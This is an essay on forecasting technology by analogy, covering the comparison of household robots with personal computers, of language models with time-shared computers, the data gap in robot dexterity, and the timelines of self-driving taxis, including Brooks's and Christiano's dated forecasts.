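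In 2007, no robot at any price could tidy a kitchen. Three years later, the $400,000 PR2 could fold towels, but TTP notes that it made many mistakes and took nearly 25 minutes per towel. Making the PR2 affordable would not have made it fold towels any faster.

The comparison between factory robots and mainframes fails for the same reason. A personal computer did the same kind of work as a mainframe, on a smaller scale. A factory arm repeats a set movement in surroundings that engineers have arranged for it, while a household robot has to cope with whatever is on the floor. So a smaller, cheaper factory arm can't clear a table, and the success of robots in car plants was no evidence that household robots would come next.

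Whittaker was right that the issue was now the software, but the software posed two different problems. Programmers needed a way to move data between sensors and motors without rewriting the code for every robot, and Robotics Studio helped with that. A robot that read its sensors in time could still fall down stairs if it didn't recognise them, so programmers also needed software that could recognise objects such as a cup, judge how to hold them and notice when they were slipping.

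Even the argument from falling prices was weaker than it looked. Processing power and range finders were getting cheaper, but industrial robots as a whole no longer were. UNECE reported in 2005 that nominal robot prices had not fallen since 2000, although buyers were still getting somewhat more for their money. Buyers also had to pay for software, accessories and engineering, which IFR estimated made a complete industrial system two or three times as expensive as the robot itself.

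TTP adds that the two industries differed. Microsoft's operating system for the IBM PC sold well because IBM and the makers of compatible machines were competing to sell hardware that could run it, and robot makers had no competition on that scale in 2010. The lack of competition probably did slow progress, but it may have been more a result of slow progress than a cause, because manufacturers would have had a good reason to compete if somebody had built a household robot worth copying.

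TTP also calls Gates's article an advertisement for Microsoft's new robotics group. That is a little harsh, but Gates did have reasons to prefer this source case. He had lived through it, and his company knew how to make the missing ingredient. A motor manufacturer might have concluded instead that robots needed better motors.

Gates was more careful than many people who repeated his title. He listed perception and grasping among the unsolved problems. In a January interview, Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), he said of robotics that one "can't predict that it's going to have the same shape that PCs did". He called cleaning an apartment a really tough problem, and pointed out that watching video on a personal computer became normal more than 30 years after the first ones appeared.

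In the same interview he compared robots to computers at two different stages. Describing how people were using robots, he said they were trying things out as they had with computers between 1975 and 1981. But he also recalled that everyone who wrote a PC application once had to write the printer software too, and said that robots were "well before even that stage". This second comparison, which concerned how much work a programmer still had to do, put robots further back and was the better guide to how far they still had to go.

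Gates and Trower left open what would count as a robot. Gates thought future machines would be so specialised that we probably wouldn't call them robots. Trower pointed to dishwashers that adjust their own temperature and to anti-lock brakes as early steps.

Spotting the flaw in an analogy doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The IEEE Spectrum article that explained why personal computers had been easier than robots also predicted that within a decade $2,000 to $4,000 would buy a reliable household robot that could fetch a beer, sign for a parcel and feed a pet. In January 2020, TTP wrote that a general-purpose robotic servant was still clearly lacking.

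### Language models as time-shared computers

In a June 2025 talk, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with the computers of the 1960s. Computers were then so expensive that many people shared one machine through terminals, an arrangement called time-sharing. Language models also run on costly hardware in data centres, and people reach them over a network. In Karpathy's view, the personal computing revolution has not happened yet for language models because running a powerful model on one's own machine doesn't make economic sense.

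Karpathy did not derive dates from this analogy. If 2025 corresponds to some year between 1960 and 1969, the equivalent of the Altair is 6 to 15 years away, between 2031 and 2040, and the equivalent of the IBM PC would arrive between 2037 and 2046. The ranges are wide because "the 1960s" covers a whole decade. To narrow them, a forecaster would have to match 2025 to a specific event, such as the opening of the first public time-sharing service.

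This comparison is about how far language models are from personal ownership. It gives no estimate of when they will become more reliable or able to do a particular job. Time-shared computers were already useful in the 1960s, but someone who hears that language models are in their 1960s could easily conclude that they are decades from being useful.

The comparison depends mainly on the premise that both technologies share a bottleneck, in this case the cost of computing for one user. Suppose that a machine costs *C* dollars an hour to run and one person keeps it busy for a fraction *u* of the time. Someone who has the machine alone pays *C*, while people who share it perfectly pay *uC* each, so sharing saves each of them

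(1 − *u*)*C*

dollars an hour. If *u* is 2% and the machine costs $10 an hour, sharing saves $9.80. At 10 cents an hour it saves less than 10 cents, and many people would pay that for privacy or convenience. The hundredfold fall in cost between the two takes about 13 years if the cost halves every two years, and under seven if it halves every year.

This analogy is better than the one between robots and computers, because it includes a cause and the machines in both cases already do what people want from them. But the bottleneck may work differently. When a computer generates text for one person, it spends much of its time fetching from memory the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Each fetch can serve many people at once. Sharing a language model therefore saves money even when every user is busy, which could keep models in data centres for longer than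 time-sharing lasted.

By the time a home computer can run the best AI model of 2025, its owner may want a newer one that only a data centre can run. Early personal computers were also far weaker than the mainframes of their day, but they were good enough for a spreadsheet or a letter. Whether people will settle for an older AI model depends on what they use it for.

Other differences could shorten the wait. Karpathy noted that computers went to governments and companies first, whereas ordinary people took up language models almost at once. Hardware makers already have a mass market, unlike the makers of 1960s computers, so costs could fall faster. Forecasters can measure the cost of running a model of fixed ability on a home computer every year, so they don't have to guess the size of this effect from history.

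## Robotics as the model for other machine abilities

Gates compared robots with computers to predict how robots would progress, but people also use robots to predict the progress of other machine abilities. Asked how soon a machine could run a law office or teach a class, someone may answer that roboticists have given impressive demonstrations since the 1960s and that nobody yet owns a robot that can clear a table. Others argue the opposite, that chatbots improved suddenly and robots are next. Both arguments depend on why robots have been slow to improve.

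### Human effort as a measure of distance

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people find draughts harder than crossing a room.

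His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, balance and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them elaborate machinery for it. Arithmetic and formal logic are so recent that selection has hardly improved our ability to do them. People do them slowly and badly, and a short program can do better. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, added that we are least aware of what our minds do best, which is one reason an engineer can't write down how she picks up an egg.

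If Moravec was right, how hard a task is for people depends on how well evolution prepared us for it, and is a poor guide to how hard it will be for engineers to automate. People find law exams harder than washing dishes, but that is no reason to expect engineers to automate dishwashing first, or to conclude that a dishwashing robot must be close once a program has passed a law exam.

The paradox is much less useful for judging how far away a capability is. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested it, and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Few researchers work on tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or that look hopeless for both, so the mismatches get most of the attention. He also denies that the paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI, and the record since 1988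 supports him on this. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet computers became good at labelling photographs in the 2010s, years before they could write a decent essay.

### Slow robots and fast language models

People who expect other abilities to take as long as robotics can point to decades of work that has not produced a machine with anything like human dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks goes back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm and hand stacking blocks. Engineers developed the two-fingered gripper, still the dominant robot hand, in the mid-1960s. Waseda University in Tokyo built a humanoid robot in the early 1970s, and Honda unveiled its own, ASIMO, in 2000.

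A forecaster who expects the same delay in teaching or law has to assume that whatever held robots back will hold back those abilities too. That would be reasonable if the bottleneck were general, for example if every human skill involved so many exceptions that no program could cover them. But if the bottleneck were physical contact, including friction, slipping and breakage, it would not affect a program that only handles text.

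Progress in language models supports the physical explanation. Brooks is not enthusiastic about these models, but he grants that their fluency exceeded what anyone expected so soon. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the annual review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) also credits AI coding assistants with real progress over the previous year or so. Robot hands with jointed fingers improved very slowly over the same period. The history of robotics was therefore a poor guide to what machines could do with text, though it may still be a good guide to jobs such as nursing or plumbing, where a machine would have to handle things.

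The argument from language models to robots starts from the fact that hand-built programs did poorly at speech recognition, image labelling and fluent writing for decades, and large neural networks trained on a great deal of data then did well. The computer scientist Rich Sutton generalised from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. On this view, robots are held back by a lack of data and computing power, and should become dexterous quickly once there is enough of both.

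### How much data robots have

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, accepts that Sutton's trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), he asks when that will happen. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Text alone gives a similar figure. If a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, averaging three-quarters of a word each, someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 89,000 years to read them all.

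Training robots requires video paired with the commands that moved the motors, and the internet has no comparable store of such data. People usually produce it by teleoperation, repeatedly steering a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

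That figure describes the size of the gap better than it predicts a date, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. If collectors record *d* years of data in the first year and multiply their output by *g* every year after that, the total after *n* years is

*d*(*gⁿ* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

With *d* = 1, output that doubles every year reaches 100,000 years of data in about 17 years, and output that grows tenfold every year reaches that total in six.

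Later counts of robot data are larger but still tiny by comparison. *PrimeSim* (2026) pooled 30,110 hours of demonstrations, or about 3.4 years, from 22 robot platforms. *HumanScale* (2026) puts the total public supply of robot data at about 20,000 hours and describes HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of video of human activity. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

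| Data | Years of recording | Count from |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 100,000 | Goldberg |
| YouTube | 35,000 | Goldberg |
| HumanNet, video of human activity | 114 | *HumanScale* |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots | 22 | Goldberg |
| Pooled robot demonstrations, public and private | 3.4 | *PrimeSim* |
| All public robot data | 2.3 | *HumanScale* |
| Largest teleoperation dataset, mid-2025 | 1 | Goldberg |

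The bottom rows don't show a growth rate, because Goldberg was describing one dataset, while the *PrimeSim* total combines datasets that many groups had collected separately. It also includes data from simulated robots and handheld grippers.

A separate estimate gives a gap of similar size. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimated that Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data, had about 1/200,000 as many tokens as language-model training text.

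Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. It might need less, since developers can start from a model that has already learned from the internet what a mug looks like and what it is for, but the survey suggests that robots may ultimately need far more. The variety of the data matters as much as the number of hours. The text used to train a language model covers almost every subject, while a robot's operator may fold the same towel hundreds of times, and 22 years of parcel-handling data includes no dishes.

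### Substitutes for robot data

Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A video of a dancing robot is therefore weak evidence that the same robot will soon load a dishwasher.

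Video of people is plentiful, but researchers disagree about how much robot data it can replace. Goldberg thinks nobody will be able to recover precise finger movements from flat video in the foreseeable future. *HumanScale* uses 5,000 hours of HumanNet video for the first, general stage of training, and its subtitle claims that video shot from the wearer's point of view can outperform real robot data for that stage. Such video is also far cheaper, since even a low-cost teleoperation station is about $20,000 and needs a trained operator. *PrimeSim* instead used robot demonstrations throughout, because matching human hand movements to robot commands adds complications. It argues that the available robot data, public and private together, now roughly equals the video collections that earlier models relied on.

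Even a successful first stage leaves work to do on the robot. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) points out that human video doesn't directly provide actions that a robot can carry out. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between what a shared model has learned and what a particular robot needs to act on it. For example, a robot with two rigid fingers can't copy a grip that uses five soft ones.

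Demonstrations also leave out much of what a robot needs to learn. *Teach and Grow* (2026) explains that near-collisions, unstable grasps and the awkward positions that follow an earlier mistake are least likely to appear in a set of successful demonstrations. A robot that has only watched people succeed therefore has little to go on when a plate starts to slip.

Goldberg proposes collecting data by putting robots to work and recording what they do. A large but not absurd fleet of 10,000 robots, running day and night, would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. But customers only pay for robots that are already useful, and general-purpose robots aren't. Goldberg would therefore start with narrow jobs such as sorting parcels, use conventional engineering as well as learning to make the robots reliable enough to sell, and then move to similar jobs. If he is right, the pace of progress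 depends on how quickly companies find commercial uses for robots. Language models had no such constraint because people had already written the text for other reasons.

### The dispute over touch

Brooks thinks the companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data, so more of it won't help. Figure, one of these companies, plans to teach its robots from first-person video of people. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. In his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) said that newcomers think robotics is about specifying motions, whereas he thinks it is about deciding what forces to apply, with the motions as a result. A camera can record how fingers close around an egg, but a safe grip looks almost the same as one that is about to break the shell.

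Brooks's most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with it once she has one, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the kind Johansson studied, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks says that no laboratory has built anything with the sensitivity such tasks need.

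But she did light the match, and she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The experiment therefore shows that fingertip sensation makes the task much easier, but not that a machine must have it. One reader of the essay added that a person who learned a skill with touch and then lost that sense is a poor model for a machine that learned without it from the start. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from other people's and falls short of what factory work or nursing requires. People routinely use touch to pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into.

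Surgery is a harder case for Brooks, and it came up when Goldberg discussed his concerns in *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, a December 2025 episode of The Investor's Podcast. For about two decades, most surgeons who operated through robots felt nothing from the instruments and sutured by watching how the thread and tissue moved. So cameras can be enough for some delicate work. But the surgeons had spent their lives learning with their own hands how tissue and thread behave, and a robot trained only on video lacks that experience.

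Brooks also argues from the history of machine learning that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers prepared the data in ways that suited human senses. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image systems used networks that recognise a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models work on tokens, which depend on the invention of writing. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back.

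This argument is weaker than it looks as a claim about preparation, because newer image models called vision transformers have much less of that structure built in and still do well when trained on enough pictures. It is stronger as a claim about recordings, because people took photographs and wrote things down for other purposes long before anyone trained a network on them, but they have never recorded touch in the same way.

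A third reader raised probably the best objection. Language models mastered language from text alone, though many people once thought this impossible because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. Perhaps enough video would likewise make up for the missing sense of touch. But as the same reader recognized, language models needed an internet's worth of text, and no comparable amount of data on dexterity exists.

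Some robot-learning researchers avoid the problem by letting the robot practise, so that it meets real forces. *Mulligan* (2026) compares several systems that do this. In HiL-SERL, developed by Sergey Levine and colleagues at Berkeley, a person corrects the robot while it learns by trial and error. The robot trained to fit side panels to a piece of IKEA furniture, with 20 demonstrations and about two hours of practice for each panel. RL-100 took about eight hours to learn an unscrewing task. The *Mulligan* robots practised inserting a marker, threading a nut and routing a cable. The cable task took 244 minutes of recorded robot time, including tests but not pauses or resets. The papers count training time differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

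The robots needed hours of practice, far less than 100,000 years, and tasks such as threading a nut involve the kind of contact that Brooks says video leaves out. But each robot was learning one task with known objects in a fixed setting. If a household robot needed four hours of supervised practice for every task in every kitchen, few people would want one. It is not yet known whether practice on many tasks makes the next one much quicker to learn, as it did for language models.

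Brooks expects some progress from touch. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand about ten centimetres from the operator's own. The operator's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the force at the robot's joints, while sensors in the robot hand record the contact. He says this goes beyond visual data but is still far from capturing everything a person feels.

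### Robots at work in 2026

Most robots that work without a remote driver do one job. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote in August 2026 that iRobot, which he co-founded, had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His current company, Robust.AI, has wheeled carriers in warehouses and factories across North America, and he says it runs no remote operations for them. Ambi's sorting machines also run autonomously, although a few times an hour they drop a package and people help. Newer home robots, such as Amazon's Astro and the Matic vacuum cleaner, navigate a house well but can't manage a step.

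Robot hands have improved where engineers simplified the problem. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile, and now do it better than any gripper with fingers. The soft cup adapts to the object, and packaging companies have changed their bags to suit it. Suction grippers need little sense of touch, and Brooks thinks visual data alone might be enough to train them.

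Humanoid robots depend much more on people. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies show videos of humanoids handling objects autonomously, but use teleoperation in all their in-person demonstrations of handling. He added that their current plans for robots in customers' homes all involve a remote operator. A robot tidying a kitchen under remote control provides useful evidence about its motors and grippers, but none that it could do the job alone, because the operator supplies the ability being forecast.

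Brooks lists other problems, including batteries that last minutes and robots that can't get up after a fall. Falls are also dangerous. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that keeping it balanced takes at least eight times the energy, which can go into a flailing leg if the robot falls. He advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot. More training data might reduce falls but wouldn't make the robot lighter, so humanoids could have enough data and still not be safe to work next to people.

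He sells a rival kind of robot and sometimes overstates his case. He wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work, but Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, began moving plastic bins for a paying customer in a Georgia warehouse in 2024. People with the opposite interest agree with his broader point. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which the heads of several robot companies tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics said the technology wasn't yet good enough to make the idea work, and compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

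Robotics engineers as a group seem doubtful too. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work* reports on a conference debate in China over whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority of the thousands attending voted no beforehand, and even more did afterwards. But replacing most workers is a very high bar, so someone could vote no and still expect a good household robot by 2035.

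### Brooks's dated forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts, which he has reviewed every year since. He gave most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year. By his own account, the robot forecasts stood as follows in August 2026.

| Capability | Forecast made in 2018 | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter: laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2026 | None |
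| The same, as an expensive product | No earlier than 2030 | None |
| The same, as an affordable product | No earlier than 2035 | None |
| Dexterous hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Not available |
| Helping elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one |
| Carrying a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

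None of these forecasts has proved wrong, but a "no earlier than" forecast is hard to get wrong. If nobody ever builds a robot that can handle the stairs and clutter of a home, Brooks will have been right about all three home-navigation dates. He deserves credit for the forecasts mainly because other people were predicting earlier dates. For example, he cites the head of one humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

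Brooks says he was too optimistic about the pace, and that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home-navigation products are at risk because the laboratory demonstration hasn't happened. In January 2026 he also no longer expected to see parcel delivery deployed this decade.

The forecast about hands is more informative because it has a latest date as well as an earliest one, though Brooks wrote "I hope!" next to the latest date, 2040. In March 2025 he added that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Both forecasts can be true if good hands arrive between 2037 and 2040, or if a robot hand can count as dexterous while being far worse than a person's.

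Scoring Brooks's home navigation forecast also depends on what counts as a home robot. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots because their fast-moving legs make them unsafe around children and they can't do anything useful once they arrive. But his forecast as written only requires a robot that can get around the house, so a judge who counted four-legged robots might decide that the demonstration has already happened, or is much closer than Brooks thinks.

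The word "humanoid" may cause the same problem. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, but with wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups for hands. Someone who forecast humanoids in homes by then could claim success even if the robots couldn't button a shirt.

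## Self-driving cars: what was forecast and what happened

In 1987, at a robotics conference in Santa Cruz, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Brooks recalls in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he was in the audience, and he calls the demonstration monumental. By October 2026, people could hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat in 15 American metropolitan areas, but they could not buy one that drives itself everywhere. People who cite self-driving cars as a warning against optimism are thinking of this gap of almost four decades.

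### From the autobahn to paying riders

Freeways lack much of what makes driving hard for a machine, since they have no junctions or pedestrians and all the traffic on each side goes one way. DARPA's desert races tested driving on rough ground. No vehicle finished in 2004, and five finished in 2005. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to mock city streets on a disused air force base in California, where the entrants had to park, merge and give way to each other and to cars with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. The contest was still a demonstration, because DARPA kept the public off the streets.

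Google began its own project in 2009 with engineers from the race teams, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon, who later led it. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. For most of those years an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. In 2019 only 400 approved people could use Waymo's trial service in Phoenix. In October 2020 it began offering the public rides with nobody behind the wheel in part of Phoenix's suburbs, the first service of its kind.

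In San Francisco, the timing of driverless services depended on regulators as well as engineers. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got its permit for a driverless passenger service on 2 June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo applied that December, and the CPUC approved its application eight months later, on 10 August 2023, in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). Later that year a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about it. General Motors suspended the service and closed it permanently in December 2024.

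### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025, ten by February 2026 (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026), and 14 in September (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Las Vegas became the 15th in October, with invited riders and a service area of only 24 square miles.

These areas differ so much in size that the number of cities is a poor measure of progress. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and a few dozen in Denver. Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and later passed 500,000. California alone accounted for about 357,000 a week in September, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

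Growth has been uneven. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and did not resume until the end of July. Its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's.

The safety record is the best evidence that the technology works. Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury. It estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies they had about 185 instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

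The percentage for serious crashes is less certain because they are so rare. In the data to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer than at the human rate, a reduction of 94%, which means about three crashes instead of an expected 50. If worse luck had made it nine, the reduction would have been 82%. Waymo did the analysis itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures don't measure how safely they would drive on an unfamiliar country road.

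Waymo's finances are less impressive. Its parent, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the group of newer businesses that includes Waymo lost about $4.4 billion in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for service in new territory.

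### The people who help the cars

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can send images to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route. Waymo (2026) says about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

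Estimates of how often self-driving cars need help vary widely. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed it every few miles. Hubbard's California data show 161,824 stops with remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. But that count leaves out help given while a car was moving.

Staffing gives a rough check on the higher estimate. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February. If they had asked for help every three miles, each of the 70 workers would have had to answer about 113 requests an hour, day and night. The true rate is probably between the two estimates.

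The average can also mislead, because many cars may need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends staff a request to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked junctions. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

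Brooks had a smaller encounter on the steep street where he lives. A delivery truck had stopped there with a nine-foot load sticking out from its tail lift, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in the road and forced it to back up, but it tried twice more before it turned round and left. He thinks a remote worker finally gave it directions. He wrote that a human driver would have understood the situation and turned round at once.

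### What executives and engineers forecast

Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla were much too early. In 2015 he predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said that in about two years people would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. In April 2019 he promised that within a year there would be a million Teslas that could drive without anyone paying attention.

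Brooks answered the last of these by predicting, correctly, that on 31 December 2020 no Tesla taxis would be taking paying members of the public wherever they chose, on ordinary streets, without a safety driver. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October of that year, Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of December, but a month later he promised only to double it.

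In August 2026 Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's taxis still had a human driver, either in the car or in another car following it. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that by late October Tesla's zone in Houston covered about 250 square miles, roughly as much as Waymo was adding elsewhere in a single week.

Urmson was also too optimistic at first. He once hoped his son would never need a driving licence, because driverless cars would be plentiful by 2020. By 2019 he was saying they would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". People often quote only that phrase. A reader of Brooks's essay collected fuller versions, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in lasting decades.

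He was right about the small deployments, since Waymo opened in Phoenix the next year. His forecast of tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years was too high. Almost seven years later, Waymo, the American leader, had 3,000.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. But the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recalls that most of the experts he spoke to in 2016 thought driverless services were unlikely to be common by 2023. Both accounts are plausible, because executives had investors to impress and engineers talking in private did not. The claim that "the experts" were wrong about self-driving cars may therefore be true of executives' public forecasts but not of engineers' private ones.

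### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano began betting at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, and in April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. The three people he talked to who worked on self-driving cars said that even 50% seemed crazy.

He lost, because in July 2023 only Phoenix clearly qualified. Even a generous count, including cities with waiting lists and cities where Cruise had only announced a service, came to about eight.

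Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30–40%, because he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject and ten cities is a lot. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. His lost bets don't settle whether 60% was too high, since an event with a 60% probability fails to happen four times in ten. The eventual date somewhat supports his view that he was not wildly wrong. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, 118 months after April 2016, which is about a third longer than the 87 months he had allowed. Musk's two-year forecast from 2015 was still unfulfilled after eleven years.

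In 2023 Christiano gave a new median forecast of another 2.5 years, or until about January 2026, before a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Whether he was right depends on the definitions of "the public" and "city".

If invited riders count, he was very close. Of the main cities in Waymo's ten areas in February 2026, all but Orlando were among the 50 largest by population within the city limits. San Jose, which Waymo already served as part of the San Francisco area, would bring the count to ten. If only one city per metropolitan area counts, the tenth came in April, when Waymo invited its first riders in Nashville.

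The date is later if the service has to be open to anyone with the app. According to Waymo (2026), the service opened fully in Nashville on 25 June, Dallas on 4 August and Houston on 20 August. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October 2026. Counting one city per metropolitan area, Waymo reached ten of the 50 largest that day, almost nine months after Christiano's median.

The original bet required ten cities of any size, so Orlando can count. On the same strict reading, Waymo met that condition between 20 August and 14 October, depending on when its service fully opened in Miami and Orlando. On 8 July the company wrote that anyone could hail its cars in over ten cities, but its later announcements about Dallas, Houston and San Antonio show that this was not yet true.

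Christiano also gave a median of 3.5 years, or early 2027, for a harder condition. The service in each city has to cover more than half of all commutes, after accounting for bad weather and trips outside the zone. Small zones like the one in Las Vegas would probably not meet this condition.

He had warned in 2023 that the exact date would depend on many chance events. In January 2026, for example, Waymo asked for permission to serve a wider area of California, and CPUC (2026) approved the request on 14 August. Public rides in San Diego began less than three weeks later. An earlier decision might well have brought that date forward without any improvement in the cars.

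### Two meanings of "driverless"

Brooks's January 2018 forecasts also covered taxi services. He says that people then used "self-driving" to mean at least level 4 on the industry's scale. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, provided it stays within a set area and the weather is suitable. Level 5 removes those limits. Brooks thinks a car that calls a remote worker for help falls short of level 4.

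Sources differ on whether the remote workers who help robotaxis count as drivers. A report from Senator Markey's office (2026) on seven companies criticises their secrecy about these workers, but describes them as giving approvals and clarifications while the software drives. The safety researcher Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, insists that every robotaxi has remote drivers. He also thinks that whether the car and its helper are safe together matters more than whether the car will eventually do without the helper.

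The choice of definition changes the score of Brooks's forecasts.

| Service forecast in 2018 | No earlier than | First achieved, if remote help is allowed | First achieved, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | October 2020 if Phoenix's suburbs count, otherwise June 2022 | Not yet |
| Ten major US cities | 2025 | February 2026 | Not yet |
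| 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet | Not yet |
| One major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | By January 2025, in San Francisco, if roughly the right spot is good enough | Not yet |
| Every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | 2035 | Not yet | Not yet |

By the strict definition, Brooks has made no mistakes, but only because none of these things has happened. By the loose definition, he did well on the ten-city forecast, although he had also expected the cars to work with human drivers at other times. He may have been a few months too pessimistic about the first city. His largest possible miss is his forecast for a service with arbitrary pick-up points. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

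Brooks still lists that forecast as open because people assist the cars. In August 2026, however, he agreed to count services with remote help when judging his 50-city forecast. This made the 50-city forecast more likely to fail, but he was confident it would hold anyway. If he also counted those services when judging his forecast about pick-up points, that forecast could turn out to be wrong.

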